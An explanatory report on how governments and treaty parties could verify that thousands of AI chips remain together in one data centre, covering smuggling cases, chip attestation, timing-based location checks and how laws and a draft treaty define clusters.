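# Verifying that a large number of AI chips are co-located in a single data centre

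## The problem, and the terms needed to follow it

Co-location verification means checking that a stated set of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, is together in one facility at the same time. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 of these chips for one data centre, and a year later the seller's government wants to know whether they are all still there. The firm says they are, but the invoices and delivery notes it can produce only show where the chips were when they arrived.

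Governments have reason to ask where AI chips are. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). One customer, Megaspeed, came up by name. Huang said in his written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent press reports had raised new questions and Nvidia was still investigating (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

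Nobody knows the size of the trade. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whom she interviews, says such figures are uncertain because researchers extrapolate from the ten or so schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and have to guess what share of the whole those represent. He also explains that sellers lose track of chips because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each handover. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months.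 That shipment was close in size to the 10,000 chips in the example, which would be worth about $375 million at the same price of roughly $37,500 a chip.

### Chips, clusters and the links between them

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Manufacturers commonly mount eight of them in a server, a computer with its own ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Servers sit in racks, cabinets about the height of a person that supply them with power and often cooling. At eight chips to a server, the firm's 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. Some newer designs put 72 chips in one rack, so the whole purchase would fit in about 139 racks.

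A cluster is a set of chips on a network fast enough for them to work together on one job. That network, called the interconnect, consists of the links between chips inside a server, between servers in a rack, and between racks across the building.

Training is the job that uses the interconnect most heavily. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until its outputs improve. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each small batch, chip *i* has computed a correction *g*ᵢ for all the parameters. Every copy must then receive the same average correction, (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*, or the copies diverge and the chips are no longer training one model. The chips therefore exchange and average their corrections after every batch, many thousands of times in all. The largest models do not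 fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the model itself among chips, which then pass intermediate results to one another several times within a single batch.

At two bytes per parameter, one set of corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, about what a fast data-centre network gives each chip, moves that in four seconds. An office line of one gigabit a second needs almost 27 minutes, and the chips do nothing useful for most of that time. Developers usually avoid this wait by putting the chips in one building, although methods that exchange less data let them train across several sites.

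Chips on one fast network can finish some joint tasks faster than scattered chips can, so in principle a verifier could use timing to check a claim of co-location.

### Prover, verifier and attestation

The firm in the example is the prover, the party that holds the chips and makes a claim about them. The verifier is the party that wants proof of the claim, such as a regulator, a seller or another state. Cryptographers use both terms and assume that the prover may cheat.

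Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, apply the two roles to a data centre under a possible international agreement. Their design would put taps on every information-carrying wire between the cluster and the outside world. The taps record a short fingerprint of all the data that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate facility check it. The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust, which makes sense because the prover houses the chips and controls the power, cabling and software. The taps cover only the chips behind them, so a verifier relying on this scheme would still need some way to know that the declared chips had not been moved to another site.

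Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and state, is the main tool for learning about a chip from a distance. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier sends the chip a new random number each time, so that the prover cannot replay an old answer. The chip uses its secret key to sign this number and a digest of the firmware it is running, and returns both with the signature. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

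*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) reports that processors, AI chips and network chips can already show an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Aarne calls the existing tools a patchwork. He proposes extending them across an entire data centre and combining them with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that third parties can check. He says much of this still needs research, and that it needs precise standards before a law or an agreement could refer to it.

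The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* recommends attestation for confirming that a security repair has worked, even when the flaw could make a device misreport its own state. This works only if neither the flaw nor an owner with a motive to tamper can compromise the part of the chip that signs the reply. A basic signed reply also does not show which building the chip is in. Ten thousand valid replies show that 10,000 genuine chips exist and are reachable over a network, but those chips could be spread across forty buildings.

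### The open problem

Very little published work treats co-location as a separate question. The usual starting point is a short passage by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a long list of research questions that appeared in a journal in April 2025. In section 5.2.1, on verifying where chips are, they begin with smuggling and observe that nobody can currently tell where an exported chip is or who owns it. To locate a single chip, they suggest measuring how long its replies take to reach a network of trusted servers.

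They treat verifying that a large number of chips are together in one data centre and "have not been resold or dispersed" as a separate task. They name two candidate methods. One is a proof-of-work challenge, a computation so large that only many co-located machines could complete it in the time allowed. For this they cite a 1999 cryptography paper by Jakobsson and Juels. The other is mutual attestation, in which the chips verify their identities directly to each other. They also mention a non-technical alternative, physical inspection of data centres, which other researchers had already proposed.

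Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues pose the problem but do not work out a protocol. They do not say how large the computation should be for a given number of chips, how long the prover should have to complete it, how close two chips must be to count as co-located, or what a verifier should conclude when most chips answer but some do not. A catalogue of open problems does not need to settle these questions, but a policymaker who cites the passage as a solution has misread it.

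### What a check would be for, and what its mistakes would cost

A check can pass a set of chips that is not all there (a false pass) or fail a set that is (a false alarm). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose one chip in 200 is broken or out for repair on any given day. Then 50 of the 10,000 will not answer, even though none has been sold. A verifier who requires all 10,000 to answer will raise an alarm at every check, but one who accepts 9,900 lets the owner sell 50 chips and claim they are out for repair. How much slack is tolerable depends on which of three uses the check serves.

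The most immediate use of such verification is in export control, to show that exported chips have not been resold. Avellar points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export controls are only as effective as their enforcement, which requires a way to verify compliance. Nvidia will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming a chip's identity and location, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, and Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's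 access to AI chips*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee text of March 2026, which accepts on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination as one way to comply. Of these measures, an inventory is the closest to a co-location check, because the tracking tools check chips one at a time.

After a false pass, the missing chips stay missing, and the government may well license the same buyer's next order. Even a small gap can matter, because under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A check that overlooked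 7.5 per cent of the 10,000 chips would miss that many.

A false alarm exposes an honest firm to an investigation and perhaps the loss of its supply. The same rule suggests how harsh the consequences could be. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its checks on customers. This provision concerns customers, not the location of chips. But if legislators wrote a co-location requirement the same way, a data centre might lose its next shipment because of a network fault during a check.

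A second use would arise if states agreed to limit AI development and had to keep an inventory of each other's chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts such a treaty. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, so long as the parties monitor them. According to the draft's commentary, verifiably consolidating most AI chips is feasible because sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, but it becomes harder as fewer chips are allowed outside monitoring. The commentary also describes undeclared chips as a significant challenge, which intelligence gathering and surprise inspections could help address. A co-location check would not help find chips that a state never declared, but it could show that previously declared chips had not been moved to an undeclared stockpile.

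A false pass does much more harm here than in a smuggling case, because one state would be assembling a secret project while the others held back their own work because they trusted the count. The others might even be worse off than with no check at all, if the good result led them to put less effort into looking elsewhere. A false alarm becomes an accusation between governments, and the evidence may not settle it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post on verification, points out that a failed technical test does not show whether the cause was covert evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, or a mistake in the checking software. An honest state may therefore be unable to prove that a malfunction caused the failure, and a cheating state can claim that one did.

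The third use is to find the clusters that could train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the procedure: locate the AI chips, set aside the facilities that could not support a large training run (for example, because they have few AI chips), and verify that the remaining facilities are not conducting one.

This reverses the prover's incentive. The firm with 10,000 chips wants to show that it has them all, whereas the owner of a secret training cluster would rather appear to have a few hundred. A check that relies on chips responding can establish only a minimum number of chips in one place, because the owner can keep others off the network during the test.

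A small data centre can still fall under the November rule if it is linked to others. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities on a common network that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a similar difficulty with a ban on large runs, since violators would probably work covertly, for instance by distributing the training widely.

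In this third use, a false pass means that the verifier dismisses a site as too small while a prohibited run goes ahead there, perhaps with help from other sites. A false alarm puts a harmless facility, such as one that runs weather models, under unnecessary monitoring. Its owner has to give inspectors access to the building and perhaps to some trade secrets, and the inspectors have less time for other sites.

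## Co-location told apart from location, connection and capacity

When the firm says that its 10,000 chips are "all still there", it could mean several things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. The table separates six claims. In each row, "the stated set" means the 10,000 chips that the firm points to when it makes the claim.

| Claim | What must be true of the stated set | What else follows |
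|---|---|---|
| Identity | These are the chips that the seller shipped | None of the other five |
| Location | Each chip is inside the area permitted for it | None of the other five |
| Co-location | All the chips are in one facility at one time | Location, if that facility lies inside every chip's permitted area |
| Connection | A network of a stated bandwidth links all the chips | None of the other five |
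| Capacity | Together the chips deliver a stated number of operations per second | Connection, if the chips had to exchange data quickly to reach that rate |
| Completeness | The prover has no AI chips outside the set | None of the other five |

Location and co-location sound alike but have different logical forms. To confirm location, a verifier can take the chips one at a time, on different days, and each chip may have its own permitted area. Co-location requires one facility and one moment that hold for every chip. Write *x*(*c*, *t*) for the position of chip *c* at time *t*, *A*(*c*) for its permitted area and *F* for a facility:

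- Location: for every *c*, there is a time *t* at which *x*(*c*, *t*) lies in *A*(*c*).
- Co-location: there is one *F* and one *t* such that, for every *c*, *x*(*c*, *t*) lies in *F*.

A firm that spread its chips over forty buildings in a permitted country would meet a location requirement but not a co-location requirement. If it moved all its chips into one hall in a prohibited country, they would still be co-located, so proof that the chips are together is little help against smuggling unless the verifier also learns which facility they are in. The two requirements coincide only when the permitted area is a single building and the verifier checks every chip at the same moment.

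Capacity can mean either the sum of the manufacturer's ratings or the rate the chips achieve on a real job. Nvidia rates its H100 at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses as its unit. The ratings of 10,000 H100s therefore add up to about 10¹⁹ operations per second, even if the chips are in crates. The achieved rate is lower and depends on the network between the chips, so only the achieved rate is evidence that they are connected.

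Completeness differs from the other five claims because testing the stated set of chips cannot establish it. A verifier could open every server in the hall and still not know what chips the firm has elsewhere. The claim also needs a definition of "has", since a firm can own chips, hold them for someone else, or rent time on chips in another company's building.

Even the basic terms are unsettled. Reuel and colleagues list defining chip and cluster specifications as an open problem in its own right.

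### How long a claim stays true

Each claim describes the state of things at one moment, and some go out of date faster than others. Someone can end a connection in a minute by unplugging a cable or changing a setting on a switch. Removing 1,250 servers requires lorries and probably takes days. Identity changes only when somebody swaps hardware.

After the first check, a verifier can either repeat it or monitor the chips continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes continuous monitoring, with inspectors physically counting the chips once and then installing security cameras to make sure none leave. The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies partly on a register of clusters that each state would submit and update at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, quantity, serial numbers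 and interconnects of the chips. Each state would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval.

The register covers most of the six claims, since the rated capacity can be calculated from the chips' type and quantity. The treaty adds inspections because an entry could be almost three months old when another state relies on it, and because a state that moved chips secretly would not file a notice.

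The timing of checks within a single round also matters. If the verifier checks half the chips in the morning and half in the afternoon, the result shows that each chip was in the hall at some point that day, but not that all 10,000 were ever there at once.

### Hard cases

Whether two halls on one campus count as one facility depends on how the parties define its boundary, which could be a roof, a fence, a lease or a grid connection. For export control, a fence is enough, because an inspector can count the chips in both halls in one visit. A verifier concerned with training also needs to know how the halls are networked, since two halls on separate networks cannot easily run one training job. The parties can avoid disputes over the boundary by attaching a map to their agreement. The draft treaty's commentary cites a precedent in START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and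 the Soviet Union, in which the two sides agreed to exchange coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic weapons.

Two buildings 5 km apart with a fast fibre between them are not co-located on any ordinary reading, but they may well be connected. Light takes about 25 microseconds to travel 5 km through fibre, so the distance hardly slows a job that spends seconds exchanging data. The amount of data the fibre can carry per second matters much more. Suppose each building holds 5,000 chips, each chip has a 400 Gbit/s network port, and a single 400 Gbit/s fibre runs between the buildings. If all the chips in one building send data to the other at once, each gets only 0.08 Gbit/s, less than many home broadband lines. A useful connection claim therefore states the bisection bandwidth, which is the smallest total data rate between any two halves of the set.

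Conversely, chips can be in one building but unable to work as one cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests arranging this on purpose. Groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's text but not the corrections that training requires. The firm's 10,000 chips would form about 78 such groups, all co-located but unable to work together efficiently on a large training run.

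Chips stored unpowered in a warehouse can satisfy identity, location and co-location, but they have no connection and their capacity is only a rating. They cannot reply to messages, so a remote check gives the same result for a full warehouse as for an empty one. An exporter who wants to know whether the chips have been resold should count them as present, but needs someone to inspect the warehouse in person. States that had agreed to limit AI development would also want to count them, because the owner could install them later. The draft treaty counts broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until its technical body certifies their destruction.

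If only 9,000 of the 10,000 chips are present, the co-location claim is false, because it covers all of them. The firm may still have done nothing wrong. If the other 1,000 are at its second licensed site, every chip is in a permitted place and the location claim is true. But if the firm has sold them, and they are H100s, the buyer has more than the roughly 750 that would bring a data centre under the November export rule. A capacity test with a 10 per cent tolerance would pass the firm in both cases. It would be better to write the claim as "at least 9,900 of the listed chips" and require the firm to account for the rest by serial number.

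The count can also be right while the serial numbers are wrong. An innocent explanation is that the manufacturer replaced failed chips under warranty and nobody updated the list. Alternatively, the firm may have sold the originals and filled the racks with substitutes. A capacity test might reveal substitutes of an older model, but not substitutes of the same model. The verifier also has to decide what a serial number is attached to, because a number on the outside of a server identifies the case rather than the eight chips inside. The secret key used in attestation is inside the chip itself, so it is better evidence of the chip's identity.

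Finally, the chips may all be in one data centre while a customer in another country uses them over the internet. All six claims can be true here, because none of them concerns who uses the chips or for what. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) studies this arrangement and focuses on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres more than on the physical sites. It argues that such a company already has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, which would probably let it estimate how much computation a customer consumed and whether the job was training. The company could not currently confirm finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. A government worried about remote use therefore needs records from the operator, which even a perfect co-location check would not supply.

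### How laws and drafts define a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, combined three of the six claims. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster counted if it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI and its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links runs between them through other machines.

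The single-site condition left a gap, because a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two cities had more than 10²⁰ operations per second in total at the 16-bit rating but did not reach the threshold at either site. Developers also had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the training took place. For foreign customers who rented American cloud services, the order's default test used the same number of operations but also required training on a cluster in a single data centre, so a run split between two data centres would have fallen outside it.

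The rate was also ambiguous because the order did not specify a number format. With 16-bit numbers, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s. Nvidia's rating for the chip doubles for 8-bit numbers and doubles again with sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero, so about 25,000 H100s would reach the same rate.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that dropped the single-site condition. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s", keeps the rate of 10²⁰ and adds "without sparsity". Owners would have reported every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire or develop in the next six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It gave no reason for dropping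 the single-site condition.

The change was incomplete, because the proposed regulation kept the words "data center networking" without defining them, although the department wrote only of "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" in the explanatory part of the notice. A company could have argued that a fibre between two towns is telecommunications, not data center networking. Tripling the network speed threshold also excluded some clusters that the order had covered.

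Neither text is in force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

The draft treaty uses "or" instead of "and", so meeting any one of its three conditions is enough. Chips form a networked cluster if they "either are physically co-located", have a combined bandwidth between servers of more than 25 Gbit/s, or "are networked to perform workloads together". The threshold is also far lower, at more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

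The next table applies the three wordings to 110,000 H100s in different arrangements. It uses the chips' 16-bit rating, at which all 110,000 together exceed 10²⁰ operations per second but half of them do not.

| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal halls on one campus, with 400 Gbit/s links | Depends on whether the campus is a "single datacenter" | Covered | Covered |
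| Two equal buildings 5 km apart, with 400 Gbit/s links | Not covered | Covered if the fibre is "data center networking" | Covered |
| One hall, with 200 Gbit/s links | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| One warehouse, with no power or network | Not covered | Not covered, unless the owner plans to build a cluster within six months | Covered |
| 6,875 sites of 16 chips each, training one model over 10 Gbit/s lines | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

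One of the treaty's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip servers in the same building, with no mention of a cable between them or a common owner. A drawback of this breadth is that three unrelated companies that each kept one server in a shared building could be covered.

The bandwidth test is also unclear. According to its commentary, 25 Gbit/s between servers is faster than internet connections outside data centres, which suggests that the limit applies to each link. But the definition sums the bandwidth between servers, and thirty servers on ordinary one-gigabit office lines could exceed 25 Gbit/s in total. The drafters probably meant the limit to apply to each link, since it is intended not to affect ordinary users.

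Joint use is the most valuable of the three conditions, because it applies however far apart the chips are and however slow the network is. It is also the hardest to verify, because an inspector can see a building and trace a cable but has to know what the chips are computing to tell whether they are working together. The definition would still miss 625 separate groups of 16 chips that were idle or doing unrelated work, even though they add up to the firm's 10,000. A separate treaty rule addresses this by barring states from splitting up a cluster to escape monitoring, and from combining small unmonitored stocks or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring.

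Several recent American measures define data centres, rather than clusters, by electrical power. Florida's SB 484 (Chapter 2026-65) applies to a single location with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts. It does not add together one customer's loads at several locations, but it does include customers at a qualifying site under a "colocation" agreement (FSU Law, 2026). In the data-centre industry, "colocation" means renting space in a shared building, so a "colocation facility" may hold many owners' chips but none of those a verifier is looking for.

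Other measures draw the boundary differently. A Colorado bill, as introduced and summarised by the Colorado General Assembly, covers a new data centre above 30 megawatts or several new ones that together exceed 60. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* defines a data centre as a "facility", with one class starting at 10 megawatts and another at 100. The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* sets its threshold at more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI and similar work.

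Power is a sensible measure for the matters these texts deal with, such as electricity, water and building permits, but the texts would be poor definitions of a cluster. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the firm's 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts and would meet only Utah's lower threshold. A power threshold also cannot distinguish one fast cluster from a building full of unconnected machines.

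The export rule of November 2026 comes closer to defining a cluster because its threshold applies across linked data centres. Like the treaty's third condition, it covers separate sites that work together. It could still miss two sites that normally run separate jobs and combine only for one training run, unless the government counts that run as a link.

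## What location checks show, and why they do not add up to co-location

A location check tests whether one chip is within, or outside, a given area. The version most often proposed for AI chips relies on timing, because no message can travel faster than light. It needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, and a chip that can sign messages with its own secret key. The check has four steps:

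1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The verifier converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The signal covers the distance twice, so the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies *d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2, where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's maximum possible speed. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is at most 100 km away. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a strict verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km.

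As in ordinary attestation, the random number rules out a replayed answer, and the signature identifies the chip unless someone has stolen its key. The landmark times the whole trip on its own clock, so the verifier does not have to trust a clock at the other end. The verifier does have to trust the chip's clock in a variant where the chip starts the exchange by sending the current time, which Brass and Aarne describe in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a secure clock near the chip may be necessary to defend against replayed messages.

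The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A pass therefore shows that the chip is within the distance limit, but not how close it is. A chip in the same room as the landmark could wait a millisecond before replying and look as though it might be 100 km away. Erich Grunewald of IAPS says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

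### How timing compares with other methods

Timing is much less precise than the alternatives. The table uses the ranges that IAPS gives for each method.

| Method | How it works | Typical precision | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | The chip calculates its position from GPS signals and reports it | 3 to 100 m | Signals are easy to fake and may not reach chips indoors |
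| Nearby networks | The chip reports the phone masts, wifi networks or internet addresses around it | 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | The underlying protocols are insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
| Reply times | Landmarks time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | The result is coarse, and someone has to run many secure landmarks |

IAPS prefers reply times because the other methods are easy to fool. It cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Some newer satellite services, such as Galileo's authenticated signal, are harder to fake, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

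The low precision matters less if the verifier only wants to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The landmark then needs to be closer to the chip than to the border, and the reply must be fast enough to rule out everywhere across the border. IAPS gives the distance from Seoul to Qingdao in China as about 600 km, so a reply to a Seoul landmark within 4 milliseconds could rule out Qingdao even under the strict limit. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark there would need a reply within 0.67 milliseconds to rule it out. IAPS therefore suggests using a few landmarks for a whole continent if no restricted country is nearby, but one for each major city or subregion in much of East Asia and Eastern Europe.

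### From delay to distance on the real internet

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS traces a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. Delays can also be much longer than the distance would suggest. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Under the strict limit, a reply after 356 milliseconds puts the chip within 53,400 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so this does not rule out any location.

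A chip at its declared location can therefore fail the check because its network is slow. IAPS estimates from its own experiments with real landmark timings that the strict limit may wrongly fail a nearby chip more than half the time. The 10,000 chips from the earlier example would share one building's network connection, so they would probably fail together.

A verifier could reduce these false alarms by measuring how fast messages normally travel between landmarks in the region and using that lower speed in the formula. But the limit would then no longer be guaranteed by physics, because an owner with a private fibre line could exceed the normal speed and make a distant chip look closer than it is. The verifier therefore has to choose between a limit that honest chips often fail and one that such an owner can evade. IAPS observes that most of the academic literature assumes the owner has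 no private line, though a company that smuggles thousands of chips could afford one.

Some systems combine reply times from many landmarks into a single estimate of the chip's most likely position, rather than setting a time limit. The owner can then shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks and not others. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in 2010 that moved an estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A fixed time limit prevents this because late replies fail the check.

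### Tests on real hardware

Researchers have demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, showing that an H100 can sign a reply while a server times it. The landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, so a verifier might not need to build its own. Transformer, which reports the demonstration, gives no error figures, and without them a regulator cannot tell how often chips in their declared location would fail the check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the checks, nevertheless treats such prototypes as proof that the technology is ready.

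*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a location check on a rented cloud server with an AI chip. The fastest reply to each measuring point, combined with the speed of light, set the radius of a circle around that point, and the server had to be where all the circles overlapped. This correctly kept the true site and ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data centres around the world, but the other two remained possible. One of the 169 measuring points reported a reply too fast for its registered location, probably because the register was wrong, and the method discarded it. The test supports using timing to tell distant regions apart, but not neighbouring buildings.

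### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. It is reportedly about as accurate as looking up an internet address in a database (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*), which usually identifies the right country but often the wrong city.

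The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026. The announcement was mostly about monitoring power, temperature and faults, and did not explain how the software measures location or how accurately. The software can list chips from the H100's generation, but it can confirm a chip's identity by cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If the firm in the example owns H100s, the software could not confirm the identities of the 10,000 chips on its list this way.

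Nvidia also lets customers view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The announcement describes no test that the machines in a zone are together, so a verifier should treat even a zone of 10,000 chips as the customer's own claim, not as proof of co-location, until Nvidia explains how it checks.

Until late 2026 the software was voluntary, except for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). When Nvidia announced its wider requirement for foreign AI cloud companies on 30 November, it gave no start date and did not say how it would verify locations during government audits (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud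 esteri*, 2026). Nvidia has also not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply (TechRadar).

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. Members of the House introduced their version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar). In early December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

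Under the committee text that Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a checking mechanism for exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department could base the mechanism on timing, inspections or company statements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether timing checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing (Newsroom America). Both could be right, since Nvidia can probably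 make its chips answer a timed message but no published test shows how often the answers would be wrong across tens of thousands of chips on ordinary networks.

The text that Rehman quotes would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, to confirm that a chip has not gone to a country of concern. If the strict limit failed half of all compliant chips, the department would receive so many reports that the few real cases of smuggling would be hard to find.

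The Act is about whether chips have gone to countries such as China, which is a question of location. Suppose the firm's data centre is in Malaysia and it quietly sells 2,000 of its 10,000 chips to another Malaysian company. A timing check designed for the Act would correctly pass all 10,000, because none has gone to a country of concern. A government that wanted to detect the sale would need a different check.

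### Why 10,000 passes do not place the chips in one building

Suppose that a verifier tests all 10,000 chips from one landmark, every chip replies within a millisecond, and the verifier is willing to assume that the signals travelled through fibre. The argument that this falls short of co-location goes as follows:

1. Each pass shows that a chip is somewhere within 100 km of the landmark.
2. Two chips that pass may be on opposite sides of the landmark, so they may be 200 km apart.
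3. Each reply gives information about one chip only. Testing a second chip does not narrow down where the first one is.
4. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,400 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium, which leaves room for many data centres.
5. The results therefore fit 10,000 chips in one building, but they fit 5,000 chips in each of two buildings, or 250 in each of forty, just as well.

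Testing more chips, or testing them more often, does not help because it does not shrink the circle in which each chip could be. Repeating the check every hour would show that all the chips stayed in the region, but the firm could still move them around inside it.

Adding landmarks can shrink the region in which a chip could be. Suppose landmarks form a ring around the data centre, each 50 km away and connected to it by a perfectly straight fibre. Each reply takes 0.5 milliseconds, so the strict limit is 75 km from each landmark. A chip that passes every test must then be within 25 km of the data centre, because any farther would put it more than 75 km from a landmark on the opposite side. Two chips that pass could still be 50 km apart. If detours make the fibres 50% longer, the limit rises to 112.5 km and the radius of the region around the data centre rises to 62.5 km.

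Moving the landmarks closer shrinks the region further. IAPS thinks that dense landmarks might make checks possible at the level of a single data centre, but says that finding large clusters would be impractical if the region were more than several kilometres across. Landmarks this dense would be expensive. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The 2024 IAPS paper estimates that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so the two estimates must assume quite different networks.

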